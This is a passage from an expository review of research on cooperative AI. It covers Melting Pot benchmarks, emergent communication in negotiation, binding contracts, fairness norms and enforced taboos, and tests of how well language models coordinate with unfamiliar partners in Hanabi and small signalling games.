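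The Clean Up results fit poorly with claim B, that only mixed-motive games can teach certain cooperative skills. Agents learned to look after a public good in the common-interest version of the game, but in the mixed-motive version, which kept the incentive to free-ride, they learned to free-ride instead.

Training in mixed-motive games taught agents to cope with unfamiliar, greedy agents, which training in the common-interest versions often did not. This gives some support to the narrower reading of claim B, which covers only skills that involve temptation. But the agents learned something closer to self-defence than to judging whom to trust.

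Most of the tests in these games call for conditional cooperation. An agent should clean the river if that will lead others to join in, and hunt stag only with other stag hunters. There are exceptions. For example, an agent playing with seven unconditional cooperators scores highest by defecting. Leibo and colleagues conclude that doing well across all the tests will require agents that can balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation. Neither kind of reward reliably produced such agents.

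According to Claim C, mixed-motive training is necessary for cooperating well. These results show only that it was not sufficient, since a billion steps in a mixed-motive game did not by themselves produce cooperation that carried over to strangers in the same game. The experiment can't show whether a skill carries over to a different game, because observations and actions differ between games, so a policy trained in one can't simply play another.

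### The second version

Each result from 2021 came from a single training run. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) used three runs and expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Shared-reward agents again did worse overall, and they were again the only ones to do significantly better than random play in Clean Up. This time they also did best in Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest.

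That is close to the opposite of the earlier result in Stag Hunt, and it is hard to say why, because both the tests and the training had changed. A3C, under a new name, rose from last to first among the three algorithms, probably because the researchers had added a component that rescales rewards. If a technical fix like this can reorder the algorithms, a modest difference between two scores is weak evidence about cooperation. The result for Clean Up is more secure because it held both times.

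Scores can also mislead in simpler ways. When Agapiou and colleagues watched agents play a game called Coins, they found that none had learned to cooperate. Every agent had still scored well, because random play set the bottom of the scale and does terribly in that game. In Collaborative Cooking, scores stayed close to random, and in some tests the random agent beat all the others because it kept out of the cooks' way.

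Agapiou and colleagues nevertheless hold a view quite close to claim C. They like to think of training as a chance for a group of agents to form its own "artificial civil society", with conventions, norms and institutions. They see obstacles such as free-riding as useful because overcoming them pushes agents to develop social abilities. Their agents mostly did not overcome these obstacles, but the team used standard algorithms and did not tune them carefully.

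### A contest that rewarded the wrong thing

In 2023, more than 100 teams entered a contest to build better agents for four of the games: Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a planting game and a game about dividing territory. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final, which used 51 tests that no entrant had seen. Eight of those teams beat the best earlier agent.

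The winning entry followed rules that its designers wrote separately for each game, and it learned nothing, including how to cooperate. It also had a method for telling the designers' own agents from strangers and a search routine for finding routes. The designers then watched it play and adjusted the rules.

The contest's organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked entries only by what the entrants' own agents earned, and unfamiliar agents often did poorly when playing with high-scoring ones. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only unfamiliar agent and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found such problems especially severe among hand-written entries, and concluded that a future contest should use several measures of welfare.

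Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later tried to work out which social abilities the entries had. Trivedi and colleagues had labelled each test with the abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. For each ability, Tešić and colleagues assumed that an entry had a chance θ of meeting the demand when a test required that ability, and a chance ρ when it didn't. They multiplied these chances across all the demands to predict the entry's score, then found the values of θ and ρ that best fitted the real scores.

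The leading entries stood out mainly for their high ρ, meaning they did best on tests that required none of the labelled abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher values for reciprocity and for following conventions. These profiles are tentative, because only a few tests required certain abilities and some labels always occurred together, but they are another reason not to treat a high score as a measure of cooperative competence.

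Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an unsolved problem. The successor contest they planned, for language-model agents, took place in 2024 in a text-based setting called Concordia. For agents that learn from scratch, *SocialJax* (2025) provides nine mixed-motive games that run on graphics processors, which makes long training runs much faster but doesn't settle what agents should train on.

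### A language model in the same games

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested an agent with no training in the games. They built it around GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and gave it 30 tests from four Melting Pot games. Two were versions of rock-paper-scissors, and the other two were two-player versions of Collaborative Cooking and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

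The model did not have to work from the screen, as the trained agents did. It received a text description of what it could see, a memory of past events, and prompts that explained the rules. It did not learn what strategy the other player would use, and had to infer this during the game:

1. The model guesses the other player's strategy in words, such as "always plays rock".
2. It uses each of its leading guesses to predict what the player will do next.
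3. A correct prediction earns the guess a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of −1. The guess's value V then changes to V + 0.3 × (reward − V).
4. Once a guess reaches a value of 0.7, the model bases its plans on it. Until then, it uses its latest guess.
5. The model breaks its plan into small goals, and a conventional program finds the route to each.

A guess that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold, because its value rises to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers the value to 0.23, so the agent quickly drops a guess that stops working.

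Cross and colleagues compared this agent with three simpler language-model agents, which shared its prompts and route-finding but did not score guesses in this way. They also compared it with PPO and OPRE, two agents trained in the games by reinforcement learning. The table shows average rewards with some of the partners.

| Game and partner | Hypothetical Minds | Best simpler language-model agent | PPO | OPRE |
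|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, skilled | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
| Cooking, unhelpful | 426.8 | 398.1 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, always defects | 21.9 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 34.5 |

In the cooking game, the language model agent, Hypothetical Minds, far outscored the trained agents, but this is weaker evidence about cooperation than it seems, because OPRE had never properly learned to cook and Hypothetical Minds had the recipe in its instructions. The comparison with PPO is more informative. PPO did moderately well with a skilled partner but scored nothing with an unhelpful one, while Hypothetical Minds coped with both. Cross and colleagues attribute PPO's failure with the unhelpful partner to self-play, which had accustomed it to a partner who did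 half the job.

Hypothetical Minds also did well in two-player rock-paper-scissors, a zero-sum game, averaging 13 to 64 points depending on the type of opponent. OPRE averaged almost exactly 0 against every type, even opponents that always played rock. In the eight-player version, Hypothetical Minds did best in six of the eight tests and lost points on average in the other two.

OPRE won the Prisoner's Dilemma overall, averaging 48.8 points across the ten tests to the language model's 40.8. Cross and colleagues think this was mainly because their agent often crossed the map for tokens even when there were some nearby, while OPRE collected them efficiently. The scores against a constant defector support this explanation. The best response there is to defect, which takes little social skill, yet all the language-model agents finished more than 10 points behind OPRE.

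Hypothetical Minds scored highest with a tit-for-tat partner despite this handicap. It cooperated more consistently than the simpler language-model agents and sometimes forgave a defection, so it avoided their cycles of retaliation. Against bots that defected at first and later switched to tit-for-tat, it defected until they switched and then went back to cooperating. Agents in the 2021 experiment had failed to learn this conditional cooperation, which the model managed without ever being rewarded in the game.

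This counts against claim C, though human designers supplied part of the skill. They designed the agent to form theories about other players and test them, and the simpler agents without that help did clearly worse with tit-for-tat. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also did much worse than GPT-4 in the same framework. All three models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to how much help a current one would need.

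## Negotiation, contracts and norms: experiments on single skills

A Melting Pot score reflects several skills at once, and none of the benchmark's games lets players talk. Smaller experiments isolate communication, commitment or norms, which makes it easier to distinguish what agents learned in mixed-motive games from what the researchers supplied.

### Bargaining over fruit

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents from scratch to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game has up to five of each item, and each agent has its own private values of 0 to 10 points per item. The agents take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's latest offer. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies unpredictably between 4 and 10 turns, because an agent that knew it had the last offer could demand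 nearly everything.

Both agents can gain because they value the items differently. In one game, they had five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry to divide. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. In the last recorded offer, B asked to keep four peppers and one cherry, which would give B 32 + 3 = 35 points and A 8 + 28 + 1 = 37, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

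These two agents could see each other's proposals. In other runs, Cao and colleagues hid the proposals and let the agents send strings of arbitrary symbols instead. An agent then had to accept or refuse a split it couldn't see, based only on the symbols. The symbols were cheap talk, meaning that sending them didn't reduce an agent's reward or commit it to anything.

The researchers also varied the reward. Selfish agents each received their own points, while "prosocial" agents each received the sum of both agents' points, which made the negotiation a common-interest game.

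Selfish pairs earned 77% of the best possible joint score without communication, 75% with symbols alone, and 87% when they could see proposals as well as symbols. With symbols alone, they mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were. Game theorists call this "babbling", which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) translates for reinforcement learning as a channel the agents ignore.

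Prosocial pairs earned 95% without communication and 99% with symbols. To find out what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. For selfish pairs, it was right 21% of the time for the first agent to move and 25% for the second, compared with 20% for a classifier that saw no messages. For prosocial pairs, it was right 26% of the time for the first agent and 81% for the second. The second agent was reporting its values, and the first used them to work out the split.

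The game and the learning method stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of sharing the reward, as in Melting Pot. It counts against claim B for communication, because the informative messages appeared in the common-interest version.

The prosocial agents' language was also specific to each partner. In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners. A language emerged in only one of the settings, and there each partner used the symbols in its own way, even though all ten were talking to the same agent. The correlations between partners' symbol use ranged from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a new partner would have had no common code to learn.

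Selfish agents learned something about other players from mixed-motive games, but not how to talk to them. When partners had name tags, a selfish agent learned which ones it could exploit, and took at least 95% of what was available to it from prosocial partners.

### Talk as interests diverge

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites other researchers who also failed to get selfish agents to communicate through cheap talk, in more complex social dilemmas. But Cao and colleagues had compared only two cases, rewarding agents either for their own points or for the combined total.

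*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varied the conflict between two players gradually. A sender sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a point on a circle. Each player wants the point to be close to their own target. When the targets are 0° apart, the players have a common interest. At 180°, any move towards one target is a move away from the other.

A receiver who knows nothing about the targets misses both by 90° on average. If the sender reveals everything, the receiver hits its own target and misses the sender's by the angle between the two targets. Revealing everything therefore helps the sender only if that angle is below 90°. In training, the messages became less informative as the angle grew, and carried almost no information at about 120° and above.

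Partial conflict therefore reduced communication without preventing it. The researchers also returned to the fruit game and could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' cheap-talk result, so the earlier numbers are less reliable than they seem. After a small change to the game, selfish agents did communicate, which suggests that their original failure to communicate was partly due to the details of the game.

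*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) revisits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an informed sender reports to a receiver. It replaces the sender with a program that learns which messages earn the most reward. The receiver always knows the program's current code and responds to it as well as possible.

When the two sides want the same thing, the program learns to communicate even if it starts by babbling. Suppose it happens to send one message slightly more often when the true value is high. The receiver then guesses slightly higher after that message. The higher guess raises the program's reward when the value is high and lowers it when the value is low, so the program increasingly reserves the message for high values, and the receiver's guesses after it rise further. Calvano and colleagues prove that any code the program settles on must be highly informative.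 With 21 possible values, the program gains at least 98% of what full honesty would add to the payoff.

In the main simulations, the program never became fully honest. It occasionally sent random messages to learn, so the receiver discounted extreme reports. The program could then gain by exaggerating to offset this discounting, and it ended up using one message for several neighbouring values. When it reduced its early experimentation very slowly, however, it nearly always became fully honest.

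They also simulated a program that was rewarded most when the receiver's guess was 0.1 or 0.2 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This time the code kept changing. The program sent the same message for all the highest values. For each lower value, it learned to send the message for a higher one, then switched to another message once the receiver lowered its guess for that one. The messages were still informative enough for both sides to do better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model.

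A learner can therefore communicate usefully despite a conflict of interest, at least with a receiver who adapts as the code changes. A newcomer who knew only an earlier version of the code would misread the current messages. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication would be less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the program. Agents built on language models start with a shared vocabulary, so experiments on them test how they use a language they already have. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, has agents exchange non-binding messages in four kinds of game.

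### Contracts that nobody can break

In the fruit game, selfish agents did better when they could see proposals. Unlike the symbols, the proposals were also binding, because the game carried out any proposal an agent accepted. In research on social dilemmas, contracts give agents a similar device.

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between players under stated conditions. If the others accept, the contract is binding. In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone who defects must pay the other player 1.5. Without the contract, in the version of the game used earlier, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. With the contract, the lone defector gets 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and the other gets −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. If both defect, the payments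 cancel out. Each player therefore gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other does. Neither has to trust the other, and both do better by accepting the contract than by defecting without one.

The researchers also tested contracts in two larger games about cleaning up pollution and harvesting apples, similar to those in Melting Pot. Contracts improved the agents' joint results. But the researchers designed the available contracts by hand, and no agent could break one after accepting it. The journal version, by Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024), has nearly the same title.

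In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) later ran the contract method on the Prisoner's Dilemma without a specially chosen set of contracts or hand-written rules. The agents failed to find a contract both would accept and soon settled into mutual defection, which suggests that this preparation mattered a great deal.

Zhu and colleagues' own method leaves more for the agents to learn. Each round has three stages:

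1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone refuses, all of them act freely.

Each agent is trained to maximize only its own reward, but the updates to its proposals account for how those proposals affect the other agents' decisions to commit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero.

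The agents could also learn to take turns. In another game, both players get 0 if they choose the same action; otherwise, one gets 2 and the other loses 1. No single-round deal benefits both players, but over two rounds each can gain 2 − 1 = 1 by taking turns losing. Of the methods compared, only the one that let agents commit to several rounds at once found this arrangement.

Zhu and colleagues' agents also reached agreement more than 99% of the time when groups of two to ten decided whether to contribute to a common fund. But for this task the researchers added a training penalty for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than with no deal, so some of the agents' ability to find joint gains came from the training objective.

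These agents learned which deals to offer and accept, which is a real part of learning to commit, even though the researchers supplied the device that made the deals binding. People who sign contracts also rely on courts they did not build. But the agents could not break an agreement, so they could not learn to keep their word or to judge whether someone else would. They defected when there was no agreement, which shows that their good behaviour depended on the device.

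Their choice of deals was also purely selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other player defected, but they accepted the reverse. Training had given them some skill at making deals but not a disposition to cooperate.

### Two fair answers

A binding contract does not help if the players cannot agree on its terms. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied agents that all try to cooperate but have different ideas of a fair outcome. One of their examples is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The first player's payoff comes first:

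| First player's choice | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian, who wants the highest total, recommends Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An egalitarian, who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible, recommends Stravinsky, because 2 is more than 1. A third standard, the Nash welfare function, multiplies the two payoffs. Both concerts score 4 on this measure, but choosing between them with a coin toss that both players can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5.

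The disagreement arises because the game is lopsided. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a shared coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average and satisfy every impartial standard. In the lopsided game, two well-meaning players can both get 0. This happens when an egalitarian first player chooses Stravinsky and a utilitarian second player chooses Bach, because each picks the composer the other would rather hear.

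Stastny and colleagues trained agents to play this game repeatedly, using two methods designed to produce cooperation. The first method takes a standard of fairness as an input and trains two policies, one that does well by that standard and one that punishes. The agent switches to the punishing policy when the other player appears to defect. The second method, LOLA, has no explicit standard, and its agents account for how their behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

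Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game with a similar incentive to defect. In the concert game and a lopsided version of the coin game, their scores fell slightly when the two agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when their standards differed. In the lopsided coin game, agents with an explicit standard sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer split for defection and punished it.

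The remedy was to give each agent a list of acceptable standards instead of a single one. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that it still judges to be defection. If both lists contain the utilitarian and egalitarian standards, two agents have an even chance of matching each time, so they need about two attempts on average. This greatly improved cooperation between separately trained agents, and in the concert game they failed only when their lists shared no standard.

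However, flexible agents can be exploited. If the first player accepts either standard and its partner accepts only the egalitarian one, they will end up at the Stravinsky concert, where the first player gets 2 instead of 4. Someone who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents cannot entirely escape this trade-off between resisting exploitation and being able to cooperate with many kinds of partner.

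The researchers built in this flexibility rather than having the agents learn it. They wrote the lists and the rule for switching, and they let each agent know the other's rewards. Training in a mixed-motive game had taught the agents to cooperate with partners who shared their idea of fairness. Conventions caused similar failures in Hanabi, but Hanabi players have no reason to prefer one convention to another. In the lopsided concert game, each side can defend its choice on principle and may also benefit from it.

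### Poisonous berries and pointless rules

Stastny and colleagues' agents had a punishment policy from the start of the game. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how a group learns to punish. Their agents forage for berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison acts slowly, so an agent has trouble connecting the harm to the berry it ate.

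In some runs, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo, meaning that other agents could punish any agent that ate it. Punishment comes much sooner than the poison's effects, which makes it easier to learn to avoid the berry. But this works only after other agents have learned to recognise and punish violations, so agents must learn to enforce the rule as well as comply with it.

The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" helped the group, even though agents gave up good food and spent time punishing each other for eating it. The extra practice at punishing made agents better at enforcing rules in general, including the important one. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that the silly rule led to better outcomes in the middle stages of learning.

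Here a skill practised on one rule carried over to another, though only within the same game. The case for mixed motives is weaker, because the poison harms the agent that eats it, so avoiding the berry is in that agent's own long-term interest. The taboo mainly solves a problem of learning from delayed effects. Unlike the cleaners in Clean Up, no agent has to make a lasting sacrifice for the group. The researchers also decided what was taboo, so the agents learned to enforce and follow rules but did not have to create or agree on them.

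Agents can also learn rules without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred a group's norms by watching its members' behavior. Newcomers quickly learned the norms from experienced agents, and the norms survived as the membership changed. Groups that started without norms also converged on shared ones. But the paper leaves open what would motivate an agent to obey them. Learning a rule is a problem of inference and may not require a conflict of interest, though temptation matters more when following the rule means giving something up.

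### Which skills need mixed motives?

Commitment is the skill that best supports claim B, that only mixed-motive games can teach certain cooperative skills. When players already want the same outcome, a binding deal may help them coordinate, but they have no temptation to overcome. Such a game gives an agent little practice in deciding what to concede and what to demand in return. Zhu and colleagues' agents got that practice in social dilemmas and learned from it. But nobody trained similar agents on common-interest games and then offered them the same deals, so it remains untested whether only mixed-motive games can teach this skill.

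The evidence mostly suggests that learning to communicate does not require mixed-motive games, since agents learned to share information most reliably when they shared rewards. As in Hanabi, the likely exception is knowing when to doubt a message, and these experiments do not show that agents can do this with an unfamiliar sender.

For norms, the answer depends on the task. Agents can learn to recognise a rule by observation, and in the berry game they learned to enforce one that served the offender's interests. Settling on a fair division is a better candidate for claim B, because players with identical payoffs have nothing to divide. But Stastny and colleagues' agents trained on that problem and still needed a hand-written procedure to cope with a partner that used a different standard of fairness.

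## Language models coordinating with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn a game from scratch have to invent any language they use. In the fruit game, ten agents who all talked to the same partner still used the symbols in different ways. A language model already knows English when it starts playing. If human text has taught it enough to work well with a stranger, claim C is doubtful. Games with shared rewards offer the simplest test, since no player has a reason to deceive another.

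### What text could supply

Language models may coordinate well with unfamiliar partners because people write their conventions down, whereas self-play agents settle on private ones. Two models from different developers were trained on much of the same text, and their human partners grew up among the people who wrote it. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, start from a similar hypothesis, that natural language can give agents a shared protocol, though they also trained their model further on the games it would play.

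Training on text might help a language model coordinate even when the players can't talk. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would do. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out, and each player expects the other to notice this.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had already asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, the models had to pick any answer, guess what someone else would pick, or try to match a stranger. The agreement index is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. For example, if six of ten players choose one of five options and the other four each choose a different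 remaining option, the chance is (6 × 5)/(10 × 9) = 1/3 and the index is 5/3, or about 1.7. Random answers would score about 1.

When asked only to pick an option, seven models from three families agreed with one another more than people did. When the task was to match choices, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. There the models tended to choose whatever was in the middle, while people also used cultural cues. The models reached or exceeded the human level when asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, so they had the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted. Longer reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then took the first option in a shuffled list.

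These scores measure agreement within a group. Even if people agree with each other and models agree with each other, a person and a model may still choose differently.

### GPT-4-turbo in Hanabi and Overcooked

An early test with live partners was encouraging. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) had language models play Hanabi and Overcooked without training them on either game. They paired GPT-4-turbo with agents trained by off-belief learning and with agents trained by SAD, the self-play method whose agents do badly with unfamiliar partners.

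| Hanabi player | With a copy | With off-belief level 1 | With off-belief level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.66 | 11.33 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 | 15.00 | 12.00 |

The paper also gives SAD's score with a copy of itself as 22.00. SAD lost more than half its points when the partner changed, while GPT-4-turbo lost few or none. Each average comes from only three games, so the difference between 13.66 and 15 means little. GPT-4-turbo's result is also partly due to its partner, since the level 1 agent is a much better player and takes every hint literally. GPT-4-turbo scored lower with level 4 agents, which do rely on conventions. It may have done well with unfamiliar partners partly because it had no elaborate private conventions that they would fail to understand.

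Agashe and colleagues also gave the model a lot of help, including the rules and conventions of the game, a description of what it could see and a list of its past moves. In Hanabi, they added one step in which the model interpreted its partner's last action and another in which it checked its own choice for fatal mistakes. When it played with a copy of itself, it averaged 13.33 points with both steps in the main test and 10.33 without the interpretation step. Without either step, it averaged 4.33 and the team lost all three lives in every game.

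GPT-4-turbo played the cooking game Overcooked with a program that imitates people. It chose actions such as picking up an onion, and a conventional program worked out the steps. GPT-4-turbo outscored Carroll and colleagues' agent, which had trained with a human model, from nine of the ten starting positions. This is a good result for a model with no practice, though it rests on one game per position.

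Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, later tested 17 models in Hanabi, in teams of two to five. When the prompt listed what each player could deduce about the cards, the best models averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. In another test, the researchers had the models keep their own notes on the game and mixed two models in some teams. Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. These scores are generous because these teams kept their points after losing their last life, whereas the usual rule in this research gives them zero.

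Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 examples from o3's Hanabi games, rewarding moves that another model had rated highly. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points. Its win rate also rose from 61% to about 72% in a different game, in which ten copies of the model each propose a number, try to make the total match a hidden target, and are told only whether the total is too high or too low. So training on one common-interest game improved play in another, with no mixed motives involved. The trained model also got better at keeping track of events in long texts and slightly better at following instructions, so part of the gain may have little to do with cooperation.

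### A light that could mean either animal

Adrian Hayler, Shashank Reddy Chirra and colleagues reach a much less hopeful conclusion in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They used plain prompts and very small games because a low score in Hanabi can come from poor planning or memory as easily as from poor coordination.

The main example is the cat-and-dog game from the work on off-belief learning. Alice can use a free light to signal to Bob which animal it is, or pay 5 points to remove the wall between them. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. In this version, Alice can instead stop the game for 1 point, and Bob can stop it for 0.5.

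Suppose Alice uses the light as a signal and Bob reads it as she intends with probability p. If he guesses, they can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall gives them 5 points for certain, so using the light is better only if p is above 0.75. Nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so two strangers should put p at about one half. The signal is then worthless, and Alice should remove the wall despite the penalty. If Bob sees only a light, he should stop, because stopping gives 0.5 points and guessing is better on average only if p is above 0.525.

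The prompt told each model to aim to score well with independently developed partners. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted in its written reasoning that neither code was better, but chose "on means cat" anyway to avoid losing 5 points. GPT-5.2, as Bob, interpreted the natural meaning of a light as "dog", and the pair lost 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro did well with its own copy because it made the same arbitrary choice every time, much as self-play agents do.

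A later test ran five games for each pairing of four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2). Pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 with every partner when it played Alice.

Stronger models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time with the most reasoning and 0% with the least, compared with 49% and 26% for Grok 4.5 and 11% and 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then, but these results give no reason to expect that general progress alone will solve the problem.

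When Hayler and colleagues switched off the reasoning step in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, both models played markedly worse. Models learn much of that reasoning in post-training, so even the successes do not show how much pretraining on human text contributes by itself.

When the models were told that they were playing an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75% without this information. Otherwise it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. The drop might seem surprising, since a copy should share the model's idea of what is natural.

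Hayler and colleagues blame two weaknesses: the models often fail to recognise that no convention is in place, and they reason poorly about how a partner will read a signal. The experiments do not separate the effects of the two. Gemini's reasoning suggests a third weakness, a tendency to gamble rather than accept a certain loss, even when the gamble has a worse average outcome.

### Nine small games and a written rule

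Hayler and colleagues looked for the same problem in eight other games, then tried to fix it with a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that independent developers could agree to put in their agents' prompts. Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different but equivalent signal would work as well, and whether two players in identical positions could just as easily swap roles. These checks express Other-Play's idea of relabelling in words.

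The table shows how often two instances of the same model failed badly, for example by scoring 0 or less in the cat-and-dog game. The first number in each pair is for Grok 4.1 Fast and the second for GPT-5.2.

| Game | What the pair has to do | Failures | Failures with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Use an ambiguous light or pay to be clear | 53%, 9% | 0%, 0% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds, with time to settle on a code | 4%, 16% | 0%, 0% |
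| Permuted signals | Do the same without knowing which button shows which signal | 8%, 14% | 4%, 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the one best code or take a safe, lower reward | 23%, 10% | 5%, 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | Choose between two equally good codes and a safe, lower reward | 21%, 20% | 3%, 13% |
| Brittle bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14%, 10% | 30%, 10% |
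| Narrow tunnel | Swap places through a gap that fits one | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% |
| Matrix game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a cell with a reward | 34%, 22% | 3%, 16% |
| Permuted levers | Match levers over ten rounds, each player seeing its own numbering | 2%, 2% | 2%, 2% |

The definition worked best in games with a cautious option. In the cat-and-dog game, it brought all sixteen pairings of the four later models to exactly 5 points. A few worked examples from other games helped much less reliably.

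Caution can also make coordination worse, though. In the ten-round game, the two models averaged 96 and 83 points without the definition by agreeing on a code as they went along. With the definition, they gave up points to be clear in every round and got 50. On the bridge, Grok's failures doubled because each agent waited for the other to go first. The definition did not improve scores in a small version of Hanabi.

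Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise definitions, keeping those that raised scores in two of the games. The winning definition, about a third as long as the hand-written one, tells agents to prefer actions that would still make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. Grok did better with it than with the hand-written version.

This result matters for claim C because a few sentences in a prompt fixed a failure that might have looked like a missing skill, without any training or conflict of interest. But the fix depends on developers agreeing on the text beforehand, and that agreement is itself a convention. The text also has to suit the task, and an agent that meets strangers in many kinds of task won't always know whether to play safe or to build a code.

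### When the words carry the meaning

The light in the cat-and-dog game is a hard case for a language model. Knowing the language barely helps, because no existing text establishes whether a lit bulb means a cat. Hayler and colleagues also tried a game in which meaning does help. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and must indicate it by showing one of their own. In easy deals, the player holds an identical or similar card. In harder deals, none of the player's cards resembles the target, and the partner has to reason that the player would have shown a matching card to indicate any other card.

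Four models from four developers played this game with one another. They gave the hint expected of a person in every deal of the three simpler kinds and in 94% of those that combined similarity with ruling out. They won every game of the simpler kinds and 92% of the rest. People had averaged 75% in an earlier study. This is the best evidence for the argument from text, because the models coordinated without having practiced together.

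Alphabetical order can also serve as a convention. Hayler and colleagues had models write a complete program for both players of a game, then paired programs by different models. In the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi, one of the two codes follows the order of the letters and numbers, and most programs used it. Pairs of programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, while the safe option is worth 8. Following an order failed in the cat-and-dog game, where such pairs averaged −0.51. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order would also put the dog first in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

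When language models fail to coordinate, it is often because they have learned too many conventions from text. In the small version of Hanabi, the player receiving a hint often assumed a rule that every hinted card should be played, while the player giving the hint did not. Human players who follow such a rule know that their partners follow it too, but a model can know the rule without knowing whether its partner is using it.

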